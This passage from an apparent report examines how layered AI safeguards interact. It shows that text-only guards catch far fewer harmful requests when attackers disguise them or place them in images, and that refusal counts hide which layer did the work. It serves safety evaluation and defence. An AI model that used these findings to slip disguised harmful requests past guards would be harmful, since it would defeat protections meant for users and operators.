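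The filters in this test were weak for other reasons too. Stable Diffusion's standard image filter mainly detects sexual content, and in a separate test it passed 96.9% of images made from the control prompts. Llama Guard 4, a stronger text filter, blocked 54.4% of the culturally specific prompts but only 37.1% of those about religion. Better filters might overlap more or less than the ones in the table.

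Multimodal guards can also share false positives. *Omni-UBench* includes harmless requests worded like known attacks. GuardReasoner, MultiGuard and the general model Qwen3-Omni-30B all had high false positive rates on these requests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 37% of them. Requiring two such guards to agree before blocking may prevent few of these mistakes, because both may react to the same wording.

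### Crediting one layer with another's work

Even if a system refuses nearly every harmful request, its refusal rate doesn't show which layer is responsible. The paper *0%, 45%, or 99%* separates the guard's blocks from the generator's refusals. Anyone running the system can do this easily, because the guard replaces a blocked answer with a fixed message and the generator never receives the request.

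The researchers put WildGuard, a text-only guard, in front of two open vision-language models. They used 100 harmful requests per test and varied what the guard received:

| What the guard received | Blocked by the guard | Refused by the generator | Guard's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in the image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The attacker's disguised text | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
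| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

When an attacker disguises a request, a deployed guard receives only the disguised version. Evaluators can accidentally give it the plain version instead, because a widely used benchmark stores both side by side. The guard reduced attack success by 9 to 20 percentage points when it received the disguised text, and by 38 to 59 points when it received the plain request.

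The generator's refusals fell to about 1 in the last row because the guard had already blocked nearly everything. The generator might have refused many of the same requests if it had received them. Counts from a running system therefore can't show how much the two layers overlap. To measure the overlap, a developer has to send every request to both layers, even if one would block it.

How much a guard adds also depends on the generator behind it. InternVL3 already refused most requests that put the harmful text in an image, so a multimodal guard could prevent few further failures. But without a guard, 60% of the attacks on Pixtral 12B succeeded. Two text-only guards left that rate at 59% and 61%, while the multimodal guard cut it to 2%.

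A high number of blocked attacks can be a misleading sign of how much protection a safeguard adds. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's test on Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, but the model would have resisted nearly all of those anyway, so the results were almost the same as with no safeguard. The unusual-token filter blocked only 295 prompts but changed the results much more.

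A developer can find out what a layer adds by running the same cases with and without it, as OpenAI did for chat refusals in GPT-4o's image generator. To measure protection against attackers, the developer also has to repeat the attack on each version of the system, because different prompts may work against each one.
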